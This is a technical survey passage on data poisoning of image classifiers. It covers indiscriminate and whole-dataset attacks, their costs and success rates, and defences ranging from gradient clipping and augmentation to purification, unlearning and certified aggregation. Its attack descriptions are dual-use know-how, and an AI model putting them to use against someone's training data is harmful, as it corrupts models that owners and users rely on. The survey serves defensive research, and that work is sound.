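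Attacks succeed more often when the attacker prepares them with more surrogate networks. In Geiping and colleagues' own run of the CIFAR-10 test, the average success rate was 30% with one surrogate and 41% with six, two of each architecture. Almost all of the gain came from VGG11, where success rose from 8% to 35%. Relaxing the limit on visible changes also helps. In the 2026 tests of the detector SAGE, which allowed changes of up to 16 steps instead of 8, gradient matching nearly always succeeded against an undefended network. The standard comparison did not include MetaPoison.

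### Lowering accuracy in general

All the attacks in the benchmark had narrow goals. To lower a deep network's overall accuracy, an attacker has to change the network's predictions on thousands of test images at once, while the clean training data counteracts those changes. MetaPoison could be adapted to this goal, but it raised the error by only a few percentage points.

In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) treated the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which the attacker moves first by choosing the poison and the owner responds by training on it. If both sides take turns following their own gradients, the attacker can't improve the poison, because the attacker's objective, the loss on held-out data, depends on the poison only through the weights. Lu and colleagues therefore used total gradient descent ascent, in which the attacker follows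 the hypergradient from the early attacks on convex learners, $-M^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla_\theta A$, where $H$ is the curvature of the training loss. The attacker evaluates it at the model's current weights, without waiting for training to finish. The attacker takes some steps along this gradient, the model takes some training steps, and they repeat.

As in the generative attacks of 2017 to 2019, a separate network produces the poison, and the hypergradient updates that network's weights. Here the network produces tens of thousands of samples in one pass.

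In 2023 the same three researchers studied gradient cancelling, which turns the problem round. The attacker first picks a set of bad weights $\theta'$, then looks for poison whose gradient exactly cancels that of the clean data there:

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(f(x;\theta'),y\big) + \sum_{(x,y)\in P}\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(f(x;\theta'),y\big) = 0$$

Training would not change a model that already has those weights. Whether such poison exists depends on how much the attacker may add. If the average clean gradient at $\theta'$ has length 1 and no permitted poison sample has a gradient longer than 20, the attacker needs at least one poison sample for every 20 clean examples. With fewer, no attack of this kind can reach those weights. Even with enough poison, training from a random start may not arrive at $\theta'$.

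### Cheaper hypergradients

The slowest part of total gradient descent ascent is multiplying by $H^{-1}$ at every step. Many methods avoid this by treating $H$ as the identity matrix, which ignores curvature, or by running an iterative solver for only a few steps. In *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients*, Liao, Dangel and Yu (2026) replaced $H$ with KFAC, an approximation that other researchers had developed to speed up ordinary training.

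KFAC ignores the interactions between layers and describes each layer's curvature with two small matrices. One, $A_\ell$, records how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other, $B_\ell$, does the same for the gradients at its outputs. The layer's curvature is approximately their Kronecker product, a large matrix made of copies of $A_\ell$, each multiplied by one entry of $B_\ell$. Inverting it only requires inverting the small matrices:

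$$(B_\ell\otimes A_\ell)^{-1} = B_\ell^{-1}\otimes A_\ell^{-1}$$

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full curvature matrix has a trillion entries, while the two small matrices have a million each.

Liao and colleagues tested the approximation on linear regression, where they could compute the exact inverse. With 500 weights, KFAC's error was under 1%, compared with about 8% for ten steps of the standard iterative solver and 49% for ignoring curvature. The test favours KFAC because its formula is exact for linear regression, so its only errors come from random sampling.

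For data poisoning, they used KFAC in Lu's attack and added poison equal to 3% of the training set. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost and how long the attack took.

| Model and data | Accuracy without poison | Random-looking but fixed label flips | Lu's attack, original solver | Lu's attack with KFAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.3% | 1.5 | 2.8 (0.7 h) | 5.4 (0.4 h) |
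| Small network, MNIST | 98.0% | 0.05 | 1.5 (7.3 h) | 4.0 (3.2 h) |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 64.3% | 0.2 | 2.0 (21.5 h) | 3.4 (6.2 h) |

The better approximation made the attack stronger and faster on all three models. It lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by only about 1.1 points for each percent of poison, compared with 0.7 for the original solver. An owner might not notice a loss this small, but it would also do little harm. The network was only 64% accurate before poisoning, while an ordinary ResNet-18 reaches about 95% on the same dataset, so these results don't show how much damage the attack would do to a modern classifier. Label flipping barely affected either neural network.

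### Perturbing the whole training set

Some attacks on deep networks are reported to reduce accuracy far more, but they assume that the attacker can alter every training image. Fowl and co-authors adapted gradient matching to this setting in 2021. Their poisoned images produce gradients that match the gradient of a reversed loss, rather than that of one mislabelled target, so training on them pushes the network away from classifying clean images correctly.

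Lu and colleagues point out that the two problems look almost the same when written formally. When the attacker adds poison, the owner trains on $D \cup P$, the clean data and the poison together. When the attacker alters all the data, as Feng and colleagues did with generated noise in 2019, the owner trains on $P$ alone, so no clean examples counteract the poison.

In the same 2026 experiments, Liao's group used a bilevel attack to alter all of CIFAR-10's training images, which lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 92.4% to 42.3%. The attack took 3.8 hours. A simpler method lowered accuracy to 32.7% in under half an hour by adding noise that makes the training loss as small as possible, leaving the network little to learn.

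An outsider who can alter an entire training set has already broken into the owner's database and could do worse things with it. Altering all the data makes more sense for the use Feng's group had in mind, which was protecting one's own data from other people's training. Researchers call such data unlearnable examples. Critics say this use gives people a false sense of security. Someone who has published altered photographs can't change them again when a better training method comes along. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) point out in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* that the developer can measure the missing accuracy and adjust training to recover it.

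## 2019–2026: defences that alter training or clean the data

Detectors such as Deep k-NN and SAGE look for poison samples and delete them. Other defences keep most of the samples and try to make them harmless, either by changing how the model learns or by altering every image before training, so the defender needn't know which images are poison. These methods lower accuracy, because they also interfere with what the model learns from genuine images, or require more computation.

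### Limiting the influence of each example

A training example affects the weights only through its gradient. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, found that poison gradients tend to be longer than clean ones and to point in a different direction. They gave the name "gradient shaping" to any defence that reduces both differences, and tested the idea with an existing training method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). For each batch of $B$ examples, DP-SGD shortens any gradient $g_i$ longer than a limit $C$, then adds random noise in proportion to a number $\sigma$:

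$$\bar g_i = g_i\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B}\bar g_i + \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2 I)\right)$$

In one attack on a classifier of shopping records, the poison gradient was on average 7.46 times as long as the clean gradients under ordinary training, and 1.14 times as long under DP-SGD.

The method comes from research on privacy. Training is differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example and any set $S$ of possible models,

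$$\Pr[\text{train}(D)\in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{train}(D')\in S] + \delta$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is negligible, one training example can make an outcome at most 11% more likely. If $\varepsilon$ is 10, it can make an outcome up to about 22,000 times as likely, so the guarantee is useless in practice. A strong guarantee would also limit the effect of a few poison samples, but it requires a lot of noise. Hong and colleagues chose settings that worked against poison, regardless of how much privacy they provided, so the evidence for their defence is experimental.

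The first experiments used feature collision with a single poison sample against victims that retrained an existing model. On the shopping records, clipping alone cut the attack's success from 46.6% to 9.3%, and the classifier lost less than a tenth of its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, clipping alone cut success from 50% to 21%, but the network lost 48% of its accuracy. Combining clipping with noise gave the same protection on CIFAR-10 with a 15% loss of accuracy.

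Clipping limits the length of each gradient but not the number of gradients. When the attacker could add more samples to the shopping records, at least 94% of attacks succeeded at every clipping limit. The attacker needed an average of 5.4 samples at the strictest limit and 1.1 at the loosest. Adding enough noise reduced the attack success rate to 7%, but it also reduced the classifier's accuracy by three quarters.

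The same weakness probably explains why clipping failed against an indiscriminate attack on a linear classifier of coats and dresses. With poison equal to 40% of the clean data, the classifier lost 17.8% of its accuracy without a defence and 21.7% with one of the clipping limits. The poison consisted of 3,970 copies of one coat and 350 dresses of only two kinds. Hong and colleagues call this attack unrealistic, but Koh's group had already shown that attackers can concentrate poison in near-copies and still get past several outlier filters. Clipping worked better against random label flips, reducing the loss of accuracy from 2.8% to 1.1%.

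### Mixing and cutting images

Data augmentation costs almost nothing, and some strong forms of it also disrupt poison. Mixup replaces two training examples with a blend of both images and both labels:

$$\tilde x = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.7, a poisoned dog image blended with a clean frog image gets the label "70% dog, 30% frog", and a pixel change of 16 steps shrinks to about 11. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image onto another and splits the label in proportion to area. Cutout blacks out a rectangle, and MaxUp makes several altered versions of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss.

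In *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020) tested these methods against gradient matching. The victims were ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, with 1% poison and changes of up to 16 steps. In a second test, the attacker knew about the defence and prepared the poison on a surrogate model trained with the same augmentation.

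| Defence | Success, standard attack | Success, adapted attack | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shifts and mirroring | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
| Mixup, two images | 45% | 72% | 91.5% |
| Mixup, four images | 5% | 55% | 87.5% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.6% |
| Cutout | 60% | 81% | 91.6% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.1% |
| DP-SGD, less noise | 77% | 86% | 91.3% |
| DP-SGD, more noise | 1% | 40% | 81.6% |

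The paper describes 20 runs per setting, but several of these percentages are not multiples of 5, so the number of runs must have varied. The protection shrank once the attacker adapted, except with CutMix. Borgnia and colleagues suggest that CutMix held up because the attacker can't predict where the rectangle will fall.

The title's claim about accuracy holds for two-image mixup, CutMix and cutout, which lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. However, the adapted attack still succeeded against them at least 60% of the time. The two settings that stopped most standard attacks lowered accuracy by 4.6 and 6 points.

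The claim fits visible backdoors better. When the attacker put a small patch on every image of one class, CutMix reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 36% and raised accuracy from 85% to 94%. Accuracy was lower without CutMix because the network had learned to recognise that class by its patch, which clean test images lack. Mixup made no difference here because a blended image still contains the whole patch.

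### Adversarial training against poison

Adversarial training began as a defence against evasion. Geiping and colleagues adapted it to poisoning in 2021. Their defender makes poison during training and teaches the model to resist it:

1. Take a batch of training images and randomly put about three quarters of them in a poison group and the rest in a target group.
2. Choose a wrong label for the targets, namely the most common label in the poison group.
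3. Run a few steps of a poisoning attack, changing the images in the poison group so that training on them would push the targets towards the wrong label.
4. Train the model on both groups with all the original labels.

The defender doesn't know the real target, so it uses ordinary training images instead. But it can compute poison against the model's current weights, whereas a real attacker has to guess them from a surrogate model. Five steps of gradient matching were therefore enough, compared with 250 in the original attack.

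The attackers in the next table adapted to the defence wherever possible. Those attacking a network trained from scratch prepared their poison on a surrogate trained with the same defence, and those attacking a reused network knew its exact weights. The last two columns give the results when the defender trained against the attack being used and against gradient matching, respectively.

| Attack | What the victim trains | No defence | Practice on the same attack | Practice on gradient matching |
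|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaPoison | Everything, from scratch | 70% | 10% | 10% |
| Gradient matching | Everything, from scratch | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | All layers of a trained network | 80% | 0% | 8% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Last layer | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Feature collision | Last layer | 100% | 15% | 0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | Last layer | 56% | 25% | 3% |

Training against gradient matching thus also protected networks against attacks that work differently. The defended networks tended to assign a poison image close to the target to the target's class despite the poison's own label, as if that label were a mistake. But in the gradient-matching test, the defence reduced accuracy from 92.0% to 88.3% and increased training time from 16 minutes to more than four hours.

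Filters did better when the victim trained only the last layer. Against Bullseye Polytope with 500 poison samples, activation clustering and spectral signatures stopped every attack in under ten minutes and left accuracy at 91% to 92%. Adversarial training took 40 minutes, failed to stop 10% of attacks and left accuracy at 88.6%. The comparison somewhat favoured the filters, because Geiping and colleagues supplied them with the exact number of poison samples.

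A defended network also keeps some of its resistance when someone else reuses it. When the victim retrained the last layer of such a network in the ordinary way, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 20% of trials. A company that publishes feature extractors could therefore give its users some protection, although accuracy was again only about 89%.

Geiping and colleagues point out that mixup and cutout are simple versions of their defence. Training against an attack that lays a faint copy of the target over the poison amounts to blending pairs of images, as mixup does, and training against grey patches amounts to cutout. For visible backdoors, the simple version worked better. Searching for the most harmful patch took six hours and did not reduce the success rate of a backdoor with a small logo. Pasting in patches from other training images, as CutMix does, reduced it from 80% to 26% and took no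 longer than ordinary training.

### Dropping examples with isolated gradients

Many poison samples may contribute nothing to an attack. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) searched 500 gradient-matching samples for the smallest subset that still made the attack succeed. The attack needed about 8% of the samples (40 images) when the victim trained a network from scratch, and about 90% when the victim trained only the last layer. Yang and colleagues attribute the gap to the number of gradient components that each sample has to match. That number is far larger when the whole network is training, so few images can get close enough within the perturbation budget.

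This may explain why Deep k-NN stopped most gradient-matching attacks in the 2026 tests of SAGE even though it removed few of the poison samples. The few it removed could have included most of the ones the attacks depended on.

The effective poisons also stand out during training. Each starts from a different base image, and its gradient moves towards the target's along its own path, so after a few passes through the data it resembles neither the gradients of its class nor those of the other poisons. The defence, EPIC, trains normally for a while and then, every few passes, picks a set of representative examples, or medoids, from each class, whose gradients together lie as close as possible to all the gradients in the class. It assigns every example to its nearest medoid and permanently drops any medoid with no example but itself assigned to it. To save time, EPIC compares only the gradients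 at the input to the last layer.

With medoids equal to 10% of the data, EPIC reduced gradient matching's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 45% to 2.3%. Accuracy fell from 95.0% to 92.5%, and training took 110 minutes instead of 78. With medoids equal to 20% of the data, the attack's success rate fell to 1% and accuracy to 89.7%. EPIC also stopped nearly all Bullseye Polytope attacks on the last layer with no loss of accuracy. It cut the success rate of Sleeper Agent, a hidden-trigger attack, from 79% to 12%.

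Yang and colleagues prove that dropping these examples only slightly affects how the loss changes during training, under certain assumptions about the loss. The theorem concerns the model's performance and does not limit what poison can do. They assume that the attacker knows the defence, but for gradient matching they tested samples that the attack's designers had already published.

An attacker who knew about EPIC would want effective samples to form clusters, and even a cluster of two would escape deletion. Yang and colleagues argue that steering several samples along similar paths would take too much computation and might weaken the attack. They also expect similar base images to drift apart, but leave open whether carefully chosen ones could work. Near-copies of a finished sample would be more obvious to try, since Koh's group had used closely grouped poison samples to fool nearest-neighbour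 filters.

### Adding noise to every image

The same three researchers proposed a defence that deletes nothing. Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, start from the observation that a poison sample depends on a precise pattern of pixel changes, so further small changes can spoil it. After a few passes of training, the defender computes for each image $x$ the largest noise $\epsilon$ that barely alters the model's output:

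$$\min_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty\le\zeta}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x+\epsilon)\,\Vert\, f(x)\big) - \lambda\lVert\epsilon\rVert_2$$

The first term measures how far the predicted probabilities shift, and the second rewards larger noise. This "friendly" noise stays fixed for the rest of training. The defender also adds fresh random noise to every image at every training step. In the main tests, each kind of noise could change a pixel value by 16 levels.

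Liu and colleagues compared this defence with others on 20 versions of CIFAR-10 that they had poisoned by gradient matching with a budget of 16 steps. They trained each network for 80 passes.

| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy on clean images | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 93.5% | – |
| Deep k-NN | 75% | 93.7% | 2 h 55 min |
| Activation clustering | 45% | 87.7% | 1 h 1 min |
| Adversarial training against evasion | 60% | 92.0% | 2 h 37 min |
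| DP-SGD | 5% | 75.7% | 38 min |
| Adversarial training against poison, half of each batch | 10% | 92.8% | 3 h 41 min |
| Adversarial training against poison, three quarters | 0% | 91.3% | 4 h 30 min |
| EPIC | 0% | 90.0% | 48 min |
| Friendly and random noise | 0% | 91.5% | 37 min |

The defences in the last three rows are hard to rank by protection, because an attack that never succeeds in 20 trials could still have a true success rate of up to about 15%, but they clearly differ in how long they take. Deep k-NN's result conflicts with the SAGE tests, where it stopped most gradient-matching attacks, so its protection seems to depend heavily on how the defender sets it up. When Yang and colleagues trained undefended networks for 200 passes instead of 40, gradient matching's success rate rose from 25% to 45%, so tests on short runs can make a defence look better than it is.

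It's less clear that the friendly noise is necessary. Uniform random noise of up to 32 steps in either direction also stopped every attack on its own, with 91.6% accuracy. For two other kinds of random noise, replacing half the noise with friendly noise improved accuracy by about two percentage points.

The method did worse against feature collisions. When the victim trained only the last layer, the defence cut Bullseye Polytope's success rate from 100% to 35%, but accuracy also fell from 92% to 79%. A frozen feature extractor can't adjust to noisy images, which may explain the drop in accuracy.

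Liu and colleagues argue that an attacker who adapts to their defence would face too many possible noise patterns to prepare for. They tested this by adding the defence's noise while computing the poison for the Sleeper Agent attack. The attack's success rate under the defence rose from 21.5% to about 31%. The error ranges overlap and the test used only 24 poisoned datasets, so it is unclear whether adapting helped.

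### Purifying images with a generative model

Random noise alters an image regardless of what it shows, whereas a generative model has learned what typical images look like and can move each training image slightly towards them. This tends to remove the attacker's coordinated pixel changes, which are unlike anything in ordinary photographs.

Bhat, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *PureGen*, use two kinds of model, separately or together. An energy-based model is a network $E$ that gives typical images a low number and unusual ones a high number. The defender applies a step called Langevin dynamics many times:

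$$x \leftarrow x - \eta\,\nabla E(x) + \sqrt{2\eta}\;\varepsilon$$

The gradient term moves the image towards more typical ones, and the random noise $\varepsilon$ breaks up fine patterns. Suppose an image is a single number and $E(x) = x^2/2$, so that 0 is the most typical value. With $\eta = 0.1$, each step shrinks the average displacement from 0 by 10%, so a displacement of 1 falls to 0.35 after ten steps. An unusual but genuine image moves just as far, so the defender has to stop before the procedure erases details the classifier needs. The other option is to add some noise to each image and remove it with a diffusion model, of the kind that PCDM used to make poison.

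The generative model needs its own training data. This is a problem for a defender who doesn't trust the available data, because a model trained on poisoned images might learn the poison as a typical feature. Bhat and colleagues report that their protection holds even if the generative model's training data contains poison or differs greatly from the images to be cleaned. A defender could therefore use a public dataset on another subject.

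If the attacker has altered the whole training set, as with unlearnable examples, it contains no clean images to learn from. *ECLIPSE* (2024) assumes that the defender has a very small number of clean images from elsewhere, enlarges that set and trains a diffusion model on it. The model cleans the poisoned images by adding noise and then removing it. Some kinds of poison survive this better than others, so a further step removes what is left. *ECLIPSE* reports better results than ten earlier defences, and reports that the method withstood an adaptive attack designed by the same team.

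Purification alone cannot fix backdoor attacks that use wrong labels, because removing the patch from a mislabelled image leaves the label wrong. In *DataElixir*, Zhou, Lv and colleagues (2024) flag images whose predicted label changes while a diffusion model alters them. They then identify the attacker's target class, select suitable purified images and relabel them with a model trained for the purpose. They tested the method on nine backdoor attacks and report little loss of accuracy.

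Diffusion takes many passes through a network for every image. *PUREVQ-GAN* (2025) replaces it with a network that needs only one. This network turns the image into vectors, swaps each for the nearest entry in a fixed codebook, and rebuilds the image from those entries. If two entries lie at 0 and 1, a vector at 0.1 becomes 0. It still becomes 0 if an attacker pushes it to 0.3, but it becomes 1 if the attacker can push it past 0.5. The paper reports that between 0% and 1.64% of attacks succeeded, with accuracy of 91% to 95%, and that the method runs 50 times faster than diffusion. As with the other purifiers, these figures come from the method's own designers. None of these results comes with a proof, although some other defences that rely on denoising do have one.

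### Removing poison after training

A model's owner may discover poisoned data only after the model is in use. The owner can delete the bad samples and retrain, but this is slow for a large model. Machine unlearning tries to reach the same result by adjusting the existing weights. It began as a way to honour requests to delete personal data, and researchers including Pawelczyk and co-authors (2024) have since studied it as a response to attacks.

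The owner of a poisoned model has usually found only some of the poison, whereas a deletion request specifies exactly which data to remove. Schoepf and Foster (2024) note in *Potion* that even full retraining then fails against a backdoor, because the new model learns the trigger from the poisoned samples that remain. Their method works from a partial list of poison. It builds on an earlier unlearning technique, SSD, but is less sensitive to outliers, and it reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% with SSD to 1.41%.

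Partial removal might be more effective against gradient matching. If only 40 of 500 poison samples matter, as in EPIC's analysis, an owner who found 90% of the poison at random would leave about four effective samples. Retraining without the poison they found would probably defeat the attack, although the owner would first have to notice that a single image was being misclassified. *Delta-Influence* (2024) removes poison using influence functions, which Koh and Liang had used to make it. Its tests include gradient matching and two attacks that change labels.

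Knowing every poisoned example doesn't guarantee a repair either. *MUBox* (2025) gave several unlearning methods the full list of poisoned images in CIFAR-10 and found that their effectiveness varied greatly with the type of attack and its settings. One method, PGU, preserved the network's accuracy when unlearning 2,500 flipped labels but not 5,000.

Attackers can also target the unlearning algorithms used to repair poisoned models. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes an attack in which users contribute carefully chosen data and later ask for its deletion. Some unlearning algorithms make a quick approximate update when they can and take longer otherwise. The poisoned data trigger the slower process, so each deletion takes far more computation than the model's owner expects, even if the model's accuracy never falls.

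## 2017–2026: defences with a proven limit on the damage

Testing a defence only shows how well it works against known attacks. Outlier filters looked effective until Koh and colleagues designed attacks to evade them, and mixing images gave much less protection once attackers planned for it. A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every attack within a stated limit, including attacks not yet invented.

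### The worst loss behind a filter

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied an owner who filters the training data and then trains a classifier with a convex loss. The attacker knows the clean data and the filter, and adds $\epsilon n$ poisoned examples to the $n$ clean ones. Let $\mathcal F$ be the set of labelled examples that the filter would accept. They sought an upper bound on the model's loss that holds whatever the attacker picks from $\mathcal F$.

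If the training set is large and the model suitably regularised, the loss on test data is close to the average loss on the clean training data. Adding the loss on the poison can only raise this figure, because losses are never negative. The owner's weights minimise the combined loss, so any other weights $\theta$ give a value at least as high. For every $\theta$, the owner's loss is therefore at most about

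$$U(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ell\big(f(x;\theta),y\big) + \epsilon\max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal F}\ell\big(f(x;\theta),y\big)$$

The second term places all the poison at the single worst point that passes the filter. Suppose that some $\theta$ has an average clean loss of 0.05 and that the worst acceptable example has a loss of 2. Then 3% poison can't raise the loss above $0.05 + 0.03\times 2 = 0.11$. Any $\theta$ gives a valid bound, and a better choice gives a tighter one. The search for a good $\theta$ also produces an attack:

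1. Start with all weights at zero.
2. Find the example in $\mathcal F$ with the highest loss under the current weights, add it to the attack, and compute $U$.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the clean data and that example together.
4. Repeat until the attack has $\epsilon n$ examples, and keep the lowest $U$.

Training on these examples gives a combined loss that an attacker can achieve, and $U$ is an upper bound on the combined loss under any attack. Steinhardt and colleagues proved that the gap between the achieved loss and $U$ shrinks as the number of rounds grows. The argument requires a convex loss, which rules out neural networks, and a filter that discards too little clean data to change the model much.

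In the first tests, which used a support vector machine, the filter was given the true average of each class and rejected examples too far from it. With 30% poison, the bound guaranteed an error of at most 7% on the digits 1 and 7, and at most 10% on features of dog and fish photographs. None of the attacks tried caused an error above 4%.

On film reviews, by contrast, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%, even with this ideal filter. The reviews contained 89,527 distinct words, many of them irrelevant to whether the reviewer liked the film. These gave the attacker many ways to build harmful examples that stayed close to a class average.

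In practice, the owner has to estimate the averages from data that may contain poison. With up to 5% poison, the loss on the digits was still guaranteed to be no more than 0.12. With 30%, the attacker could change which examples the filter accepted by shifting the averages, and the error rose from 1% to 40%.

Computing the bound requires the clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues intended it for comparing defences at the design stage. The bound also limits only the average loss, so a targeted attack that changes one prediction in a thousand could easily stay within it.

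### Certificates for single predictions

A pointwise certificate gives a number $\rho$ for one prediction and guarantees that training on any dataset within $\rho$ changes of the current one would produce the same prediction for that input. The model's owner can compute it on data that may already be poisoned. If the attacker made at most $\rho$ changes, training on the clean data would have produced the same prediction.

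A certified prediction may still be wrong, because a model trained on clean data also makes mistakes. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the prediction is right and $\rho$ is at least a given size. A certificate also covers only the kinds of change it counts. For example, one that counts changes to the training set doesn't cover a poisoned feature extractor that the owner downloads.

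*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that certificates also cover backdoors, provided that the trigger wouldn't fool a model trained on clean data. An image with a trigger is an input like any other, so if its prediction is certified, poisoning within the certified limit can't change it.

### Partition voting

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtained certificates for almost any learner by making sure that each training sample reaches only one of many models. The method works as follows:

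1. Compute a number from each example's content, such as the sum of its pixel values, and use it to assign the example to one of $k$ groups.
2. Train a separate model on each group, with a fixed order and random seed, so that the same group always produces the same model.
3. Let all the models vote on each new input and return the class with the most votes. If there is a tie, return the class with the lower number.

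Assigning examples to groups by their content keeps every other example in its group when the attacker inserts one. If the owner assigned them by their position in a list, one insertion could shift all the later examples into different groups and change every model.

Suppose that 250 models vote on a picture. Cat gets 140 votes, dog gets 90, other classes share the remaining 20, and cat has a lower class number than dog. Inserting or removing a training sample changes one group, so it changes at most one vote. At worst, a vote moves from cat to dog, which cuts cat's lead by two. After 25 such changes, both classes have 115 votes and cat wins the tie. A 26th change could make dog the winner, so $\rho$ is 25. If dog had the lower number, dog would win the tie and $\rho$ would be 24. In general, with $n_c$ votes for the winning class $c$,

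$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c'\ne c}\big(n_{c'} + \mathbb 1[c'<c]\big)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where $\mathbb 1[c'<c]$ is 1 if the rival class has the lower number and 0 otherwise.

Altering a sample can count as two changes, because its new content may place it in another group. One model then loses the original and another gains the altered version. A $\rho$ of 25 therefore covers only 12 altered samples, whereas each new image an attacker submits counts as one change.

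On MNIST, Levine and Feizi split the training images into 1,200 groups of about 50. For half the test images, the vote was correct and certified against 448 insertions or removals. Accuracy without poison was 95.9%, although the average model in the vote was right only 77% of the time. Results were much weaker on CIFAR-10, where, with 50 groups, half the test images were certified against only nine changes and accuracy without poison was 70.2%.

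More groups allow larger certificates, since $\rho$ can't exceed $k/2$, but they leave less data for each model. With 250 groups, each CIFAR-10 model was trained on about 200 images, or 20 per class, and was right 35% of the time. With 1,000 groups, the vote's accuracy fell to 44.5%.

### Overlapping and random groups

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) enlarged the certificates in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* by training more models on overlapping subsets of the data. Their method, finite aggregation, splits the data into $kd$ small parts and gives each part to $d$ of the $kd$ models. Each model still trains on $1/k$ of the data, and each sample still goes to $1/k$ of the models.

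The improvement comes from counting the possible damage more precisely. Suppose that a sample reaches four models, and two vote for cat, one for dog and one for frog. If the attacker makes all four vote for dog, cat's lead over dog shrinks by $2+2+0+1 = 5$ votes. Without taking these models' votes into account, we would have to assume that it could shrink by eight.

The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for different numbers of insertions or removals.

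| Method | Models | No poison | 10 changes | 20 changes | 50 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition voting, $k=50$ | 50 | 70.2% | 46.4% | 19.4% | 0% |
| Finite aggregation, $k=50$ | 1,600 | 70.4% | 50.3% | 19.9% | 0% |
| Partition voting, $k=250$ | 250 | 55.8% | 44.3% | 34.0% | 13.6% |
| Finite aggregation, $k=250$ | 4,000 | 55.9% | 46.5% | 37.6% | 15.8% |

Finite aggregation adds at most four percentage points here and needs 16 or 32 times as many models. Levine and Feizi's CIFAR-10 models took about 1.5 minutes each to train with 50 groups. At that rate, 50 models would take 75 minutes on one graphics processor and 1,600 would take 40 hours.

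Bagging, an older way of combining models, draws each model's training data at random. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved that it also limits the effect of poison. If each model trains on $m$ random draws from $n$ examples and the attacker has altered $r$ of them, the chance that a model sees no poison is

$$\left(1-\frac{r}{n}\right)^m$$

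MNIST has 60,000 training images. If 100 of them are altered and each model is trained on 100 random draws, a model has an 85% chance of drawing none of the altered images. At worst, the other 15% of the models all switch from the winning class to the runner-up, so the winner is safe if it leads by more than 31 percentage points. Jia and colleagues proved that no larger certificate is possible without assumptions about the learner.

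In this setting, certified accuracy was 91.1% against any 100 insertions, removals or alterations. Partition voting with 1,200 groups reached 92.1% against 100 insertions but only 86.5% against 100 alterations, because each alteration counts as two changes. Wang and colleagues report that, on CIFAR-10, partition voting certified more predictions than bagging did.

Bagging's certificates can be wrong, because an owner can train on only a sample of the possible random draws. Jia and colleagues trained 1,000 models and accepted a chance of up to 0.1% that at least one of the 10,000 test certificates was wrong. They also compared bagging with differentially private training on the digits 1 and 7. With 50 poison samples, bagging's certified accuracy was 97%, while the privacy guarantee certified nothing, even with a strict $\varepsilon$ of 0.3.

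Certified accuracy can overstate the threat from an indiscriminate attack, because it is calculated as if the attacker could choose different poison for each test input, when a real attacker has to use the same poison for all of them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, compute the largest number of predictions that one set of poison can change. Wang and colleagues found that requiring the same poison for all inputs made little difference when only one sample was inserted or removed. The certified accuracy of partition voting on CIFAR-10 was 67.9% when calculated separately for each image and 68.8% when calculated for all of them together.

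Better certificates may have to come mainly from models that learn from fewer examples. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that partition voting and finite aggregation are already within a constant factor of the best possible robustness if they use the most data-efficient learner. The argument depends on an unproven conjecture, but some experimental evidence also suggests that data efficiency helps. Jia and colleagues considerably improved bagging's certificates on CIFAR-10 by giving each model a feature extractor trained on ImageNet, which they assumed was free of poison.

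### Certificates against changed labels

If the attacker can change only labels, the owner can trust the images and let every model use all of them. Levine and Feizi trained a feature extractor on all the images without their labels, then trained a small classifier for each group using that group's labels. With 1,000 groups on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 89.0%, twice the accuracy when each model had only its own group's images. Half the test images had certificates against 392 changed labels.

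Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, used random noise instead of separate groups. Imagine flipping each label in a two-class dataset with probability $q$, training a classifier on the result, and repeating this many times. The smoothed prediction is the class that wins most often. If it wins with probability $p$, no attacker can change it by flipping $r$ labels beforehand, as long as

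$$r \le \frac{\log\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\log\big(q/(1-q)\big)}$$

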